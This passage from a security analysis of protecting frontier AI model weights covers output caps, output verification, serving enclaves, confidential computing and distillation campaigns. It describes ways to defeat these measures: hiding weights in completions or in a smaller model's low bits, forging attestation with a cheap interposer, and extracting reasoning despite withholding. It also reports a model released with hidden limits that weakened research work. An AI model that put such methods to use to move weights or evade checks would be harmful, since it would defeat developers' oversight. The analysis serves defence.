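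Exact matching limits how independent the verifier's hardware can be. Xin and colleagues guarantee identical results only if both machines have the same setup, including the way they divide the model among processors. *EigenAI* (2026), which proposes audits by exact recomputation, likewise requires a single type of processor. But a developer who fears tampered hardware would want the verifier to run on chips from a different supplier. The looser statistical check allows this but becomes less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted honest results from two types of Nvidia processor, their standard score could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B.

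Researchers are working on this conflict. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes routines that should give the same result on any processor that follows the standard rules for rounding. Xin and colleagues describe *Hawkeye* (2026) as replaying a graphics processor's matrix multiplications on a CPU. That would be slow, but still practical for a verifier that checks a small sample. *Vosti* (2026) replaces testing with a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, the serving software gives each request the same answer in any batch.

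### Checks that serve other purposes

Researchers have also built several tests for whether a provider runs the model its customers pay for, but most are little help against hidden data. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model from the distribution of its one-token replies to everyday questions. A compromised server could pass by answering those questions normally and hiding data in other replies, which the test does not examine.

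Another group of methods compares the model's internal calculations. The server sends a short fingerprint of them with each answer, and the verifier recalculates it from the text. Karvonen and colleagues explain that this fails against a thief because the fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. The server could write any text, run the model over it and send a valid fingerprint.

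Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a verifier that holds the weights. The server would prove that it had done the calculation correctly, and anyone could check the proof. Older proof systems needed many minutes for each token. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces this work by having the server commit to every step of its calculation and then prove only a few steps that the checker picks at random. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the proof took 1,259 seconds to make and 46 seconds to check without the weights.

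The saving comes from proving only 5 of 163 steps. Two of the five were fixed in advance, so a single false step among the other 161 had a 1.9 percent chance of being checked. Lim and Yong calculate that it would take 37 separate audits of the same fault to reach a 50 percent chance. They also don't claim that the proofs keep the weights secret. The proof is 4.34 megabytes, about as much data as 2,200 answers. If the checker were outside the isolated network, sending the proofs would take far more outbound capacity than sending the answers, and an intruder might hide data in the proofs.

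### Combining verification with a cap

Let C be the outbound cap in bits per day, u the number of bits that a thief can hide in each token without detection, and N the number of tokens sent per day. The thief can then take out at most

L = min(C, u × N)

bits per day without detection. Because L is the smaller of two limits and not their product, the gains from the two measures don't multiply. Compression with adapters lets the developer cut the example's cap from 1 terabyte to 90 gigabytes a day. The service still sends the same 200 billion tokens, though, so an undetected thief still gets 2.15 gigabytes a day. The cap would be the smaller limit only if the developer could compress answers to less than 0.086 bits per token, and the best average on real conversations was 1.37.

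While verification works, a cap also helps by limiting N. If the cap is three times the average load, the thief can fill the spare capacity with extra completions for accomplices. Each completion can pass the check and carry its small amount of data, so N triples and the theft takes 19 days instead of 58. Shorter answers help by reducing N, and if they cut the number of tokens to a third, the theft would take almost six months.

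| Daily cap | T for a thief who avoids detection | T if verification fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 TB (three times the average load) | 19 days | 1 hour |
| 1 TB (no spare capacity) | 58 days | 3 hours |
| 90 GB (the same answers, compressed) | 58 days | 33 hours |

The last column shows why a developer with a good verifier would still want a low cap. Verification can fail to stop a theft if an intruder has reached the verifier or the log, or if the thief doesn't mind being caught. The cap then limits how much data leaves before staff react. If they need an hour to notice the alarm and cut the link, a service capped at 1 terabyte a day loses up to 42 gigabytes, a third of the compressed weights. With a cap of 90 gigabytes a day, it loses less than 4 gigabytes, or 3 percent.

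## Separate serving enclaves and who could use them

The measures described so far limit or check what leaves the isolated domain. A developer can also make the inference server harder to compromise, for instance by putting the serving machines on their own isolated network, separate from training and research.

### What changes when serving moves out

Training and research need a lot of software and the freedom to change it, because researchers write new code every day, load data from many sources and save copies of half-trained models. A serving enclave (an isolated network that only answers prompts) needs little more than a program that loads the weights, a scheduler that groups requests into batches, and the routines that run the model. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a well-designed loading program could run a wide range of models and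 might not need frequent changes. If changes are infrequent, the developer can have several people review each one.

Fewer people need access to a serving enclave, because researchers can run their experiments elsewhere. Its traffic is also more regular. During training, thousands of processors exchange data constantly, and a saved copy of the model can be several terabytes. In a serving enclave, any outgoing transfer much larger than a long answer is suspicious. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training. It also predicts that the problem will get harder as functions such as inference are considered, so moving serving to a separate enclave doesn't give the developer a ready-made standard.

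The main drawback is that each serving enclave adds another copy of the weights to defend. If each site had a 1 percent chance per year of losing its copy, independently of the others, a developer with one training site and nine serving sites would have a 9.6 percent chance per year of losing at least one. In *Security*, a talk for FAR.AI, the speaker mentioned that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops, but expected labs to confine the weights to data centers.

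A public service needs many copies of the weights in memory wherever it runs. The service in the worked example generates about 7 million tokens per second at its peak, so it needs about 350 copies if each group of processors sharing one copy generates 20,000 tokens per second. A separate enclave requires an additional stored copy and a delivery of the weights, but it puts those 350 copies out of reach of the research staff and their code.

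The split also keeps research secrets off machines that process public users' prompts. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, leave each organisation to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. An organisation can avoid much of that cost at the serving site by never storing the insight there, though the serving code still reveals the model's architecture.

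### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's 2026 design for a serving-only facility is meant to reach Security Level 5. RAND proposes a "concept-to-circuit" method, which works down from the facility's purpose to its hardware, instead of adding controls to an ordinary data center. The designers include only the features that the purpose requires, and use mathematical proof for the components that most need to be reliable.

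The partitions, one-way links and verified protocols support each other. A partition limits how far an intruder can get from one part of the facility. The one-way links, or diodes, fix the direction of traffic between partitions, and the verified protocols define which messages may cross. For example, one partition could receive a prompt and pass it through a diode to the partition with the weights, and the completion could leave through a second diode and a third partition. A proof could show that the receiving program rejects every malformed message, which would remove a common way to break in. But the proof would cover only the form of the message, so this output path would still need a cap and output verification.

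RAND says developers could build such a facility today. This seems to conflict with its 2024 report, which judged that SL5 as a whole was unattainable at the time and that serving the public at that level depended on a device that did not exist. The two assessments probably differ because the new design has a much narrower purpose. RAND also recommends that developers and others start detailed design and prototyping now, so "today" refers to the available technology, and nobody can yet give measured speeds or costs for a finished facility.

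*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a talk from March 2026, shows what such a narrow job might involve. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) described how they planned an AI data center that could withstand attacks by a state. They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, drew a generic architecture, and removed every step and feature they could do without. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited benefit. The first two columns of the table below give their choices, and the third gives the likely effect on a public service.

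| Design question | Choice | Likely effect on a public service |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, tolerates delay | No dependable live chat |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Slow updates, and a special route for every prompt |
| Design approach | Custom, for a single purpose | Higher cost and little other use for the building |
| Materials | Few physical items may enter | Broken processors stay out of use for longer |
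| People | Minimal staff on site | Slower repairs, but fewer possible insiders |

The limits on materials and people are probably the easiest to work under. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues estimated, a site with 10,000 processors would have about five unexpected failures a day. If technicians came only once a month and every failure needed a new part, about 1.4 percent of the processors would be out of use by each visit, and the developer could install spares to make up for them.

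Intermittent service is a more serious restriction. It would suit an intelligence analyst with a long report to summarise, but not someone chatting. It would also suit emergency planners better than emergency responders, so a facility for RAND's second recommended use would need better availability than Comer and Young chose.

Small groups of users also make the outbound traffic manageable. If 1,000 officials each receive 100 answers of 2 kilobytes a day, the total is 200 megabytes a day. An intruder who used all of that traffic would need about 20 months to send the 125 gigabytes of compressed weights in the worked example. If the answers were compressed at the 0.09 ratio that Rinberg and colleagues achieved, the theft would take 19 years. The developer would also know every user by name, which would make it harder for an accomplice to open an account. The public service sends 5,000 times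 as many answers a day, with almost no control over who receives them.

### Weight Enclaves

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mainly separates systems that need direct access to the weights from those that don't. Its Weight Enclaves hold all the systems that need this access, including those for training, fine-tuning, research into how the model works internally, and inference for the lab's own staff. A lab may have several enclaves, so it could reserve one for inference, but the standard does not require this.

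Each enclave must be inside a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. This could rule out training a model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data on encrypted disks. The standard mentions a daily exchange by disk as a speculative solution. Serving is easier under these rules because a serving enclave needs only one delivery of weights for each new model version.

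A developer that wants its service to survive the loss of a building still needs a second enclave with another copy of the weights. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026. It argues that governments need to decide which AI assets and workloads may go in which countries, and on what conditions. A developer could keep its serving enclaves at home and put only outer sites abroad, where an attack could interrupt the service without exposing the weights.

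Machines inside an enclave run only software that the lab has tested, approved and signed. Staff are not allowed to write and run code there interactively, which is how AI researchers often work. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the surrounding area unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. A serving team could accept these rules more easily than a research team.

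A public service could copy the layout of a Weight Enclave, but it couldn't comply with the standard's ban on external connections. The developer would have to put the public serving enclave outside the standard's network and design the link to customers separately.

The standard leaves customers out partly because it assumes that frontier models will get more of their economic value from internal research and scientific advances than from serving customers. This assumption applies to its primary use case, a lab that is close to automating AI research completely. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without help.

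If this is right, developers will have much less reason to connect their strongest models to the public. But it is a forecast about a later stage, and the standard contains no revenue figures to support it. Google's API traffic doubled in two quarters of 2026, so customer demand is not fading, and a lab may need that revenue to buy computers for its research. A lab that stops selling its best model may also lose customers to rivals that still sell theirs. The forecast seems more plausible for a lab that is well ahead of its rivals than for one in a close race.

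### Confidential inference

A separate network doesn't protect the weights from someone who already controls the operating system of a machine inside it. Confidential computing is meant to provide that protection. The processor sets aside an area of memory, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the rest of the machine cannot read. Even the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual computers on one machine, cannot read it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer versions of this in their clouds.

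Pattern Labs, a security company that has since become Irregular, worked out with Anthropic how to run a model this way. The company's chief executive had co-written RAND's 2024 report, which strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 where it is available. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key management service, a system that uses keys on other programs' behalf and decides who may have them. The weights then reach the model as follows:

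1. The server starts the approved inference program in a TEE, and the hardware calculates a hash of the program's code.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
3. The hardware signs an attestation document, which contains the hash and the temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved programs.
5. If both are correct, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
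6. The program uses its private key to unlock the weights' key, then decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

An intruder who copies the stored file gets only encrypted data. Altering the program changes its hash, so the key service refuses the request.

The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key service runs. A cloud provider's own service is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. The developer could run its own service, but would then need to protect it and connect it to the servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements as effectively meaning that the key service must run inside the TEE and the key must never leave it. This is difficult with some current hardware, because the TEE may have nowhere to store a key permanently.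 For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

The protection also has to cover the accelerators, the specialised processors that do most of the model's calculations. In the safest design, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the main processor passes on data it cannot read. In another, which is roughly how Nvidia's current products work, the main processor and the accelerator each have a TEE and exchange encrypted data. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators as insufficient because it depends on the main processor's TEE, and calls for accelerators that shut out the host machine by themselves. A third option is to connect an unprotected accelerator to the TEE, but the data then travels between them unencrypted.

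A developer could in principle avoid decrypting anything by computing directly on encrypted data. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), one system that does this generates about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 400-token answer would take more than half an hour.

Confidential hardware slows serving far less. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 percent of its throughput on four processors and about 3 percent on eight. Poor configurations lost 30 to 40 percent. Much of the difference comes from the commands that the main processor sends to the accelerator, each of which takes at least 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times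 as long when the commands were sent one at a time, and 1.04 times as long when they were bundled.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and the similar result they cite comes from Nvidia. Both companies have an interest in low figures. Asad and Grunseid measured only the overhead of the protection and did not test whether it works.

### How approved code can still leak

Confidential inference protects the weights from some attackers who control the inference server. An attacker who controls the operating system but not the program in the TEE cannot read the weights, so they cannot hide them in the completions. An attacker who controls the program itself can still steal the weights in three hours, as in the worked example, because the theft only requires reading the decrypted weights and writing the completions, and the program has to do both.

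Attestation does not rule this out. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not whether the code is correct. A malicious program therefore passes if its hash is approved.

An attacker has several ways to get a malicious program approved. The most efficient may be to break into the computers that compile the program, since even a careful review of the source code would then miss the malicious part. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds as a defence, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and check that they get identical files. The attacker would then have to compromise all of their computers in the same way. This doesn't help if the malicious code is already in the source, or in a software library that all the parties use.

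The attacker may also find an accidental flaw in the approved program, such as a faulty parser that could let a specially written prompt take control of the program. Even after the developer fixes the flaw, an attacker with access to the machine can start the old version, because its hash is still approved. To prevent this, the developer has to remove old versions from the key service's list.

The SL5 Standard also describes the composition attack. An inference program needs one operation that copies a block of memory and another that sends a block to the user. Both are harmless in the right order with the right data, but a compromised host that can choose the order might copy a block of weights and then send it. The standard suggests having the accelerator's firmware check the sequence of operations, or merging many operations into one tested routine so that the host can't rearrange them.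 According to the standard, no current commercial accelerator has a mechanism against such attacks.

Confidential inference can interfere with the other defences. Some customers want end-to-end encryption, where only their device and the TEE can read the conversation. The guard would then have no text to check, so a compromised program could replace a whole completion with stolen data. The verifier would also need the keys to use the logs for output verification. The developer could put the guard and the verifier in their own TEEs and let customers check their code too, but customers would have to trust three programs instead of one.

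### Attacks on the hardware

RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks. Commercial TEEs for servers mostly lack this protection, and since 2025 researchers have shown that attackers can exploit the gap cheaply.

The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. SecurityWeek reports that two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, while a third, TEE.fail, works on DDR5 and therefore on the latest products from Intel and AMD. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

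The memory is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so an observer can recognise a value without decrypting it. When an Intel processor signs an attestation document, it picks a new secret number for that signature and uses it to choose which values to look up in a table. On a fully updated machine, Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each table entry and watched which entries the processor read. This gave them the secret number, from which they could calculate the signing key using only one signature.

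With that key, they could sign false attestation documents on any computer. They ran AI software with no protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation check by using a valid Nvidia document from a different machine.

For a developer, forged documents may be worse than memory reading, because an attacker can make them without entering the data center. They can buy an Intel server, extract its key at home, and falsely tell the developer's key service that the approved program is running there. If the attacker can reach the service and it accepts any genuine Intel machine, it will send them the key that decrypts the weights. They would still need the encrypted file, but developers may keep it in less secure storage because it is encrypted.

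Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simple check against this. The developer signs a certificate for the unique ID of every processor it owns, and the key service refuses any processor without one. In tests, the check added about 5 milliseconds. It assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the developer's own machines, which Sakurai leaves to the organisation's guards and its control over suppliers.

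An isolated domain and confidential computing therefore each protect against some attacks that the other does not stop. The guards at the inner site make it hard to install an interposer, and a key service with no outside connection cannot respond to a stranger's server. The TEE protects the weights from an intruder who has taken over the operating system. A technician with a $1,000 device could still defeat both, so the rule that nobody works alone remains important. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors, and both Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections.

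Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. The secret is the seed for the key that signs the chip's attestation documents. If an intruder did this on one of the developer's machines, a list of approved processors would probably not help, because the forged documents would come from a processor on the list.

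Outsiders also have trouble checking how well Nvidia's part of the system works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of that part, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Confidential computing makes sense as an additional layer, but not as a reason to raise the outbound cap.

### Users inside the isolated network

Some governments can avoid the conflict between isolation and service by putting the users inside the network too. Analysts, their computers and the model are all behind the same air gap, so an ordinary completion never crosses it. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI over models in the cloud, and mentions military strategy among the uses that raise concerns. Its aim is to protect the users' data, but the same arrangement also helps protect the weights.

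If 10,000 analysts each receive 100 answers a day, the model sends out 2 gigabytes of text daily. Over a normal outbound link, this would use up RAND's 50-gigabyte monthly limit in 25 days, but text that stays inside the network doesn't count towards the limit. Only the analysts' finished work has to leave. At 20 kilobytes per analyst, that is 200 megabytes a day, which colleagues can read before its release.

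The intruder's accomplice now has to be one of the analysts. Malicious code on the server could still hide weights in the analyst's completions, but the analyst would have to get the data out of the building. The SL5 Standard's rules for such areas come from American requirements for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They prohibit wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and require everyone to pass through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. No one could copy 125 gigabytes by hand, so the accomplice would need to smuggle out a disk. Governments have long experience of preventing this, but they have sometimes failed.

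A lab can treat its own researchers the same way. The standard allows remote offices on the network if they meet the same physical rules. Encrypted links connect these offices to the data centers, and each link uses at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. The standard does not settle whether any long-distance link can be made safe enough against a leading state.

Few ordinary customers could work at guarded terminals. A drug company might send a few chemists there for an important project, but a software company will not send its programmers every time they want help with a bug.

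NVIDIA instead proposes that the provider deliver the encrypted model to the customer's own data center, where it runs in confidential hardware. The provider keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the customer controls the inputs, the destination of the outputs and the logs. This is attractive for a hospital or a bank with sensitive records, but it gives the customer's staff physical access to a machine that holds the decrypted weights. The TEE.fail attack showed that physical access can defeat this kind of hardware protection, so the provider has to trust those staff almost as much as its own. It might trust a government with well-guarded buildings that far, but it would not trust thousands of companies.

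### Selling a weaker model

A developer can also keep its strongest model inside the isolated network and sell access to a weaker one from ordinary data centers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows this. Its strictest rules apply to "covered models", which have passed a capability threshold that the lab chooses, and lower-risk models run outside the Weight Enclaves.

This protects the strongest model's weights well because no customer receives its completions, but choosing the threshold is difficult. If the developer protects only its newest model and releases each one when the next is ready, customers are always one generation behind, and a thief can eventually steal a model that is still dangerous. If the threshold is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks, every later model will probably exceed it too. The best model on sale then stops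 improving in that respect, even as competitors' models improve.

Customers could still get occasional access to the strong model. Suppose the outer site answers most requests with the weaker model and sends only one in a thousand to the inner site. Of the example's 500 million daily answers, 500,000 would then cross the boundary, or 1 gigabyte of text. An intruder who used all of that capacity would need 125 days to steal the compressed weights. If the answers were compressed to 9 percent of their size and the daily cap were set to match, the theft would take almost four years. With the same compression and the one-year cap of 340 megabytes a day, the developer could send about one request in 265 to the strong model. An intruder at the outer site could redirect more requests inward, but the cap would stop the extra answers from coming out.

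An intruder could smuggle the strong model's weights out inside the weaker model. Developers often use a strong model to help train a smaller one, and it would be convenient to do this in the same enclave and then carry the smaller model out on a disk. Suppose the smaller model has 250 billion 16-bit weights, or 500 gigabytes. Replacing the last four bits of every weight with stolen data would hide all 125 gigabytes of the strong model's compressed weights. The smaller model would probably still work well, since developers often round off more bits than that. A thief could then get the strong model's weights by stealing the smaller model, which the developer had decided not to protect.

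To prevent this, the developer can train the weaker model outside the enclave. If that isn't possible, a separate trusted machine can randomize the last bits of every weight before the disk leaves the building.

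## Copying or misusing a model without taking its weights

A rival can copy some of the model's abilities without breaking into the inner site. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the completions of a stronger teacher model. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and a rival can do the same with completions it gets through ordinary accounts. These are genuine outputs of the model, so the guard has no reason to block them.

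*Threat Model*, a page of the SL5 Standard's web edition, includes a model's outputs among the assets to protect because an adversary could use them to distill or reverse engineer the model. A lab can protect outputs this way if it keeps the model for its own use, but the purpose of a public service is to sell those outputs to users.

### Recovering weights through queries

Distillation produces a new model with different weights. A separate attack calculates the original weights from a model's answers, but it has worked only in part. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, using only the customer interface. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The recovered weights matched the real ones up to an unknown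 linear transformation. The attack also revealed the layer's width, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

Researchers spent $200 and $800 to find the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. They estimated that extracting the full layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so, to protect OpenAI's weights.

One layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues also tested the attack on the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, whose last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4 percent of the total. In 2024, they saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

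The attack relied on an option that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and it cost a tenth as much when the interface also reported token probabilities. After the researchers disclosed it, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. In the two-site design, the developer can leave the option out of the request format and have the guard pass only text. Customers who adjust the scores to keep answers within a required format would lose that ability.

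### The documented campaigns

Carlini and colleagues left open whether their kind of attack was more dangerous than distillation. Company reports since then suggest that distillation is the larger problem. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their completions) with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns. The table gives Anthropic's counts, with the three February cases first.

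| Lab | Period | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Before February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Before February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Improving training data from its own users' sessions |
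| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, long tasks, software engineering |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |

When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them, and kept the answers for training.

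Other developers report similar attacks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that used 100,000 queries. In a 2026 joint advisory on distillation, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distillation, said that the Chinese government probably knew about it, and called it the core of those companies' AI development.

The Chinese side disputes this account. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Tian is connected to the accused industry and Anthropic competes with these labs and supports export controls against China. Anthropic attributed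 the campaigns with high confidence using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. There is better evidence that large campaigns took place than that Chinese models depend on them.

### How much capability the student gains

The number of exchanges does not measure how much the student model learned. Anthropic reports significant gains from distillation in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no scores. It also found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, the developer cannot prevent the transfer of these capabilities just by blocking dangerous topics.

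Published measurements vary widely. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), training to match a teacher's output distribution helped the smallest students most.

| Student's size (weights) | Gain in competition mathematics (points) | Gain in programming (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4.30 | 3.66 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.58 | 2.44 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | 1.83 |
| 8 billion | −1.03 | 0.61 |

The larger students had plenty of room to improve. The 4-billion-weight model solved only 48 percent of the mathematics problems before distillation, so it didn't fail to gain because its score was already near the maximum. But these students are far smaller than the models the accused labs train, and the result depends on one training method.

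*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026) had more success with long tasks. The student could consult a stronger model while it worked, and then learned to work without that help. The researchers saw only the stronger model's text, as a rival would. The student scored 59.8 on the main test without help. A student that only imitated the stronger model's responses scored 55.4, and one that could consult the stronger model in training but skipped the distillation step scored 47.5. On separate tests of command-line work and software engineering, a 9-billion-weight student scored 30.3, while a 35-billion-weight model of the same generation scored 30.6.

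That comparison shows that a small model can catch up with a larger one, but the small model may still lack some of its teacher's abilities. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that equal scores on one test don't show that the student kept abilities the test doesn't measure. A rival also needs a capable model to start from and the computers to train it. Someone who steals the weights gets all the original model's abilities at once, including those nobody thought to ask about.

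### Caps and verification barely help

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which would be 0.6 percent of the 500 million daily answers in the worked example. A cap high enough to serve the other customers would therefore leave room for the rival too. Even the one-year cap would allow 170,000 answers a day, more than the total for DeepSeek's whole campaign before February.

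Exact compression doesn't stop a rival from copying a model through its answers, because the rival receives the same text after decompression. Output verification doesn't either, since it confirms that the answers came from the model, as the rival wants. Confidential computing and separate serving enclaves protect the weights but don't change the answers.

Withholding the model's reasoning does more to hinder copying, because the steps of a solution are valuable training material. But *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still learned from the summaries that commercial models show instead. Rivals also try to recover the full reasoning. Alibaba made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer by adding an instruction to every request. Anthropic's interface returns a reference in place of the hidden reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek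 misused that reference to get Claude to restore the text in a new conversation. An isolated inner site could refuse a reference outside its original conversation. Refusing every request to explain an answer would be harder, because students and programmers need explanations.

Short replies give a rival much less text to imitate, but they can still help train its model. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, to use the grades as rewards for its own model. About 130 kilobytes can hold 150,000 grades if each is a whole number from 0 to 100. A fixed format therefore prevents a rival from copying solutions, but not from using the protected model as a grader.

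### Accounts and quotas

A per-user quota limits how many answers one account can get in a day. It works against a rival with few accounts, but most of the documented campaigns used thousands. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts in the part of Alibaba's campaign between 22 April and 5 June. The last column of the table shows the average number of exchanges per account per day.

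| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 45 days | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,000 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 1,500 | 400,000 | 13 |
| Moonshot's customer requests, ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 6 |

A quota of 100 exchanges a day per account would have affected Alibaba's busiest day and Zhipu's campaign, but not the average day in the other three rows. Alibaba could still have kept up its busiest rate with 30,000 accounts. That is feasible, since Anthropic found a single reseller network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. An honest programmer whose agent makes 100 model calls on one task would use up the day's quota.

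Quotas therefore depend on making accounts hard to get. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It also tries to identify groups of accounts that belong to one organisation and block them together. Blocking them together is better than removing them one at a time, but when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Rivals also use real customers' stolen keys or buy saved conversations from resellers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such conversations, so checking the lab's own accounts would not have been enough.

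A developer serving a few thousand known officials or companies could enforce these rules much more strictly. It could check each customer in person, give each organisation one shared quota, and investigate any sudden increase in use. A service for millions of strangers has to accept more false identities or turn away more real people who can't or won't show documents.

### Making answers worse to learn from

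Another defence changes the answers so that a student model learns less from them. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtle changes to the responses sent to suspected distillers. It is hard to change an answer enough to hinder a rival's training while keeping it useful to a customer.

Allouah and colleagues tested defences of this kind on school and competition mathematics. Earlier evaluations had assumed that a rival trains a student model equally on every answer. When the student instead trained more heavily on the answers that helped it most, its accuracy against the best existing defences was roughly 50 percent higher. A real rival could also ask new questions, which the experiment did not allow, so the defences may be even weaker than these results suggest.

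Their own method combines the teacher's token choices with those of a small stand-in for the student. On the school mathematics problems, it took about 1.6 times as much teacher time as ordinary generation, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest earlier defence. In an isolated service, the verifier would also have to run the stand-in, or it would flag the altered answers as suspicious.

Customers may object even if the changes are small. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits that made it less useful for work on frontier AI models, such as training pipelines and chip design. Critics called this "secret sabotage" (The News International, *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible*, 2026), and Anthropic apologised two days after the release. It also backtracked on the policy (Dent, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged'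 researchers' work*, 2026). The agencies recommended subtle changes just three months later. A hidden change leaves honest customers with a bad answer they may rely on. With an open refusal, they know to go elsewhere, but a rival also learns which requests to rewrite.

### Using the model inside the enclave

An intruder who controls the inference server can use the model without removing it, by running it on the developer's own processors with the safeguards and logs switched off. In the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt judged this "probably considerably less bad than full exfiltration", though still able to cause huge problems. Greenblatt also guessed that a developer could make it hard for an intruder to keep doing this without eventually being detected.

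For a model that answers questions, stealing the weights seems worse than misusing the model on the developer's own systems. A thief with a copy can keep it indefinitely, retrain it and run it on as many processors as they can buy, while an intruder loses access when the developer finds them.

The judgment is weaker for agents that work alone for hours or days, because they can do lasting damage before anyone notices. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against AISI's hardest test network took 15.4 hours. Anthropic's September report describes criminals whose agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. For about three weeks, other attackers in the same group used one stolen key to an AI service to attack further victims. None of them had stolen a model's weights. They had to use commercial services, whose providers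 can monitor accounts and block requests. An intruder on the inference server might avoid both.

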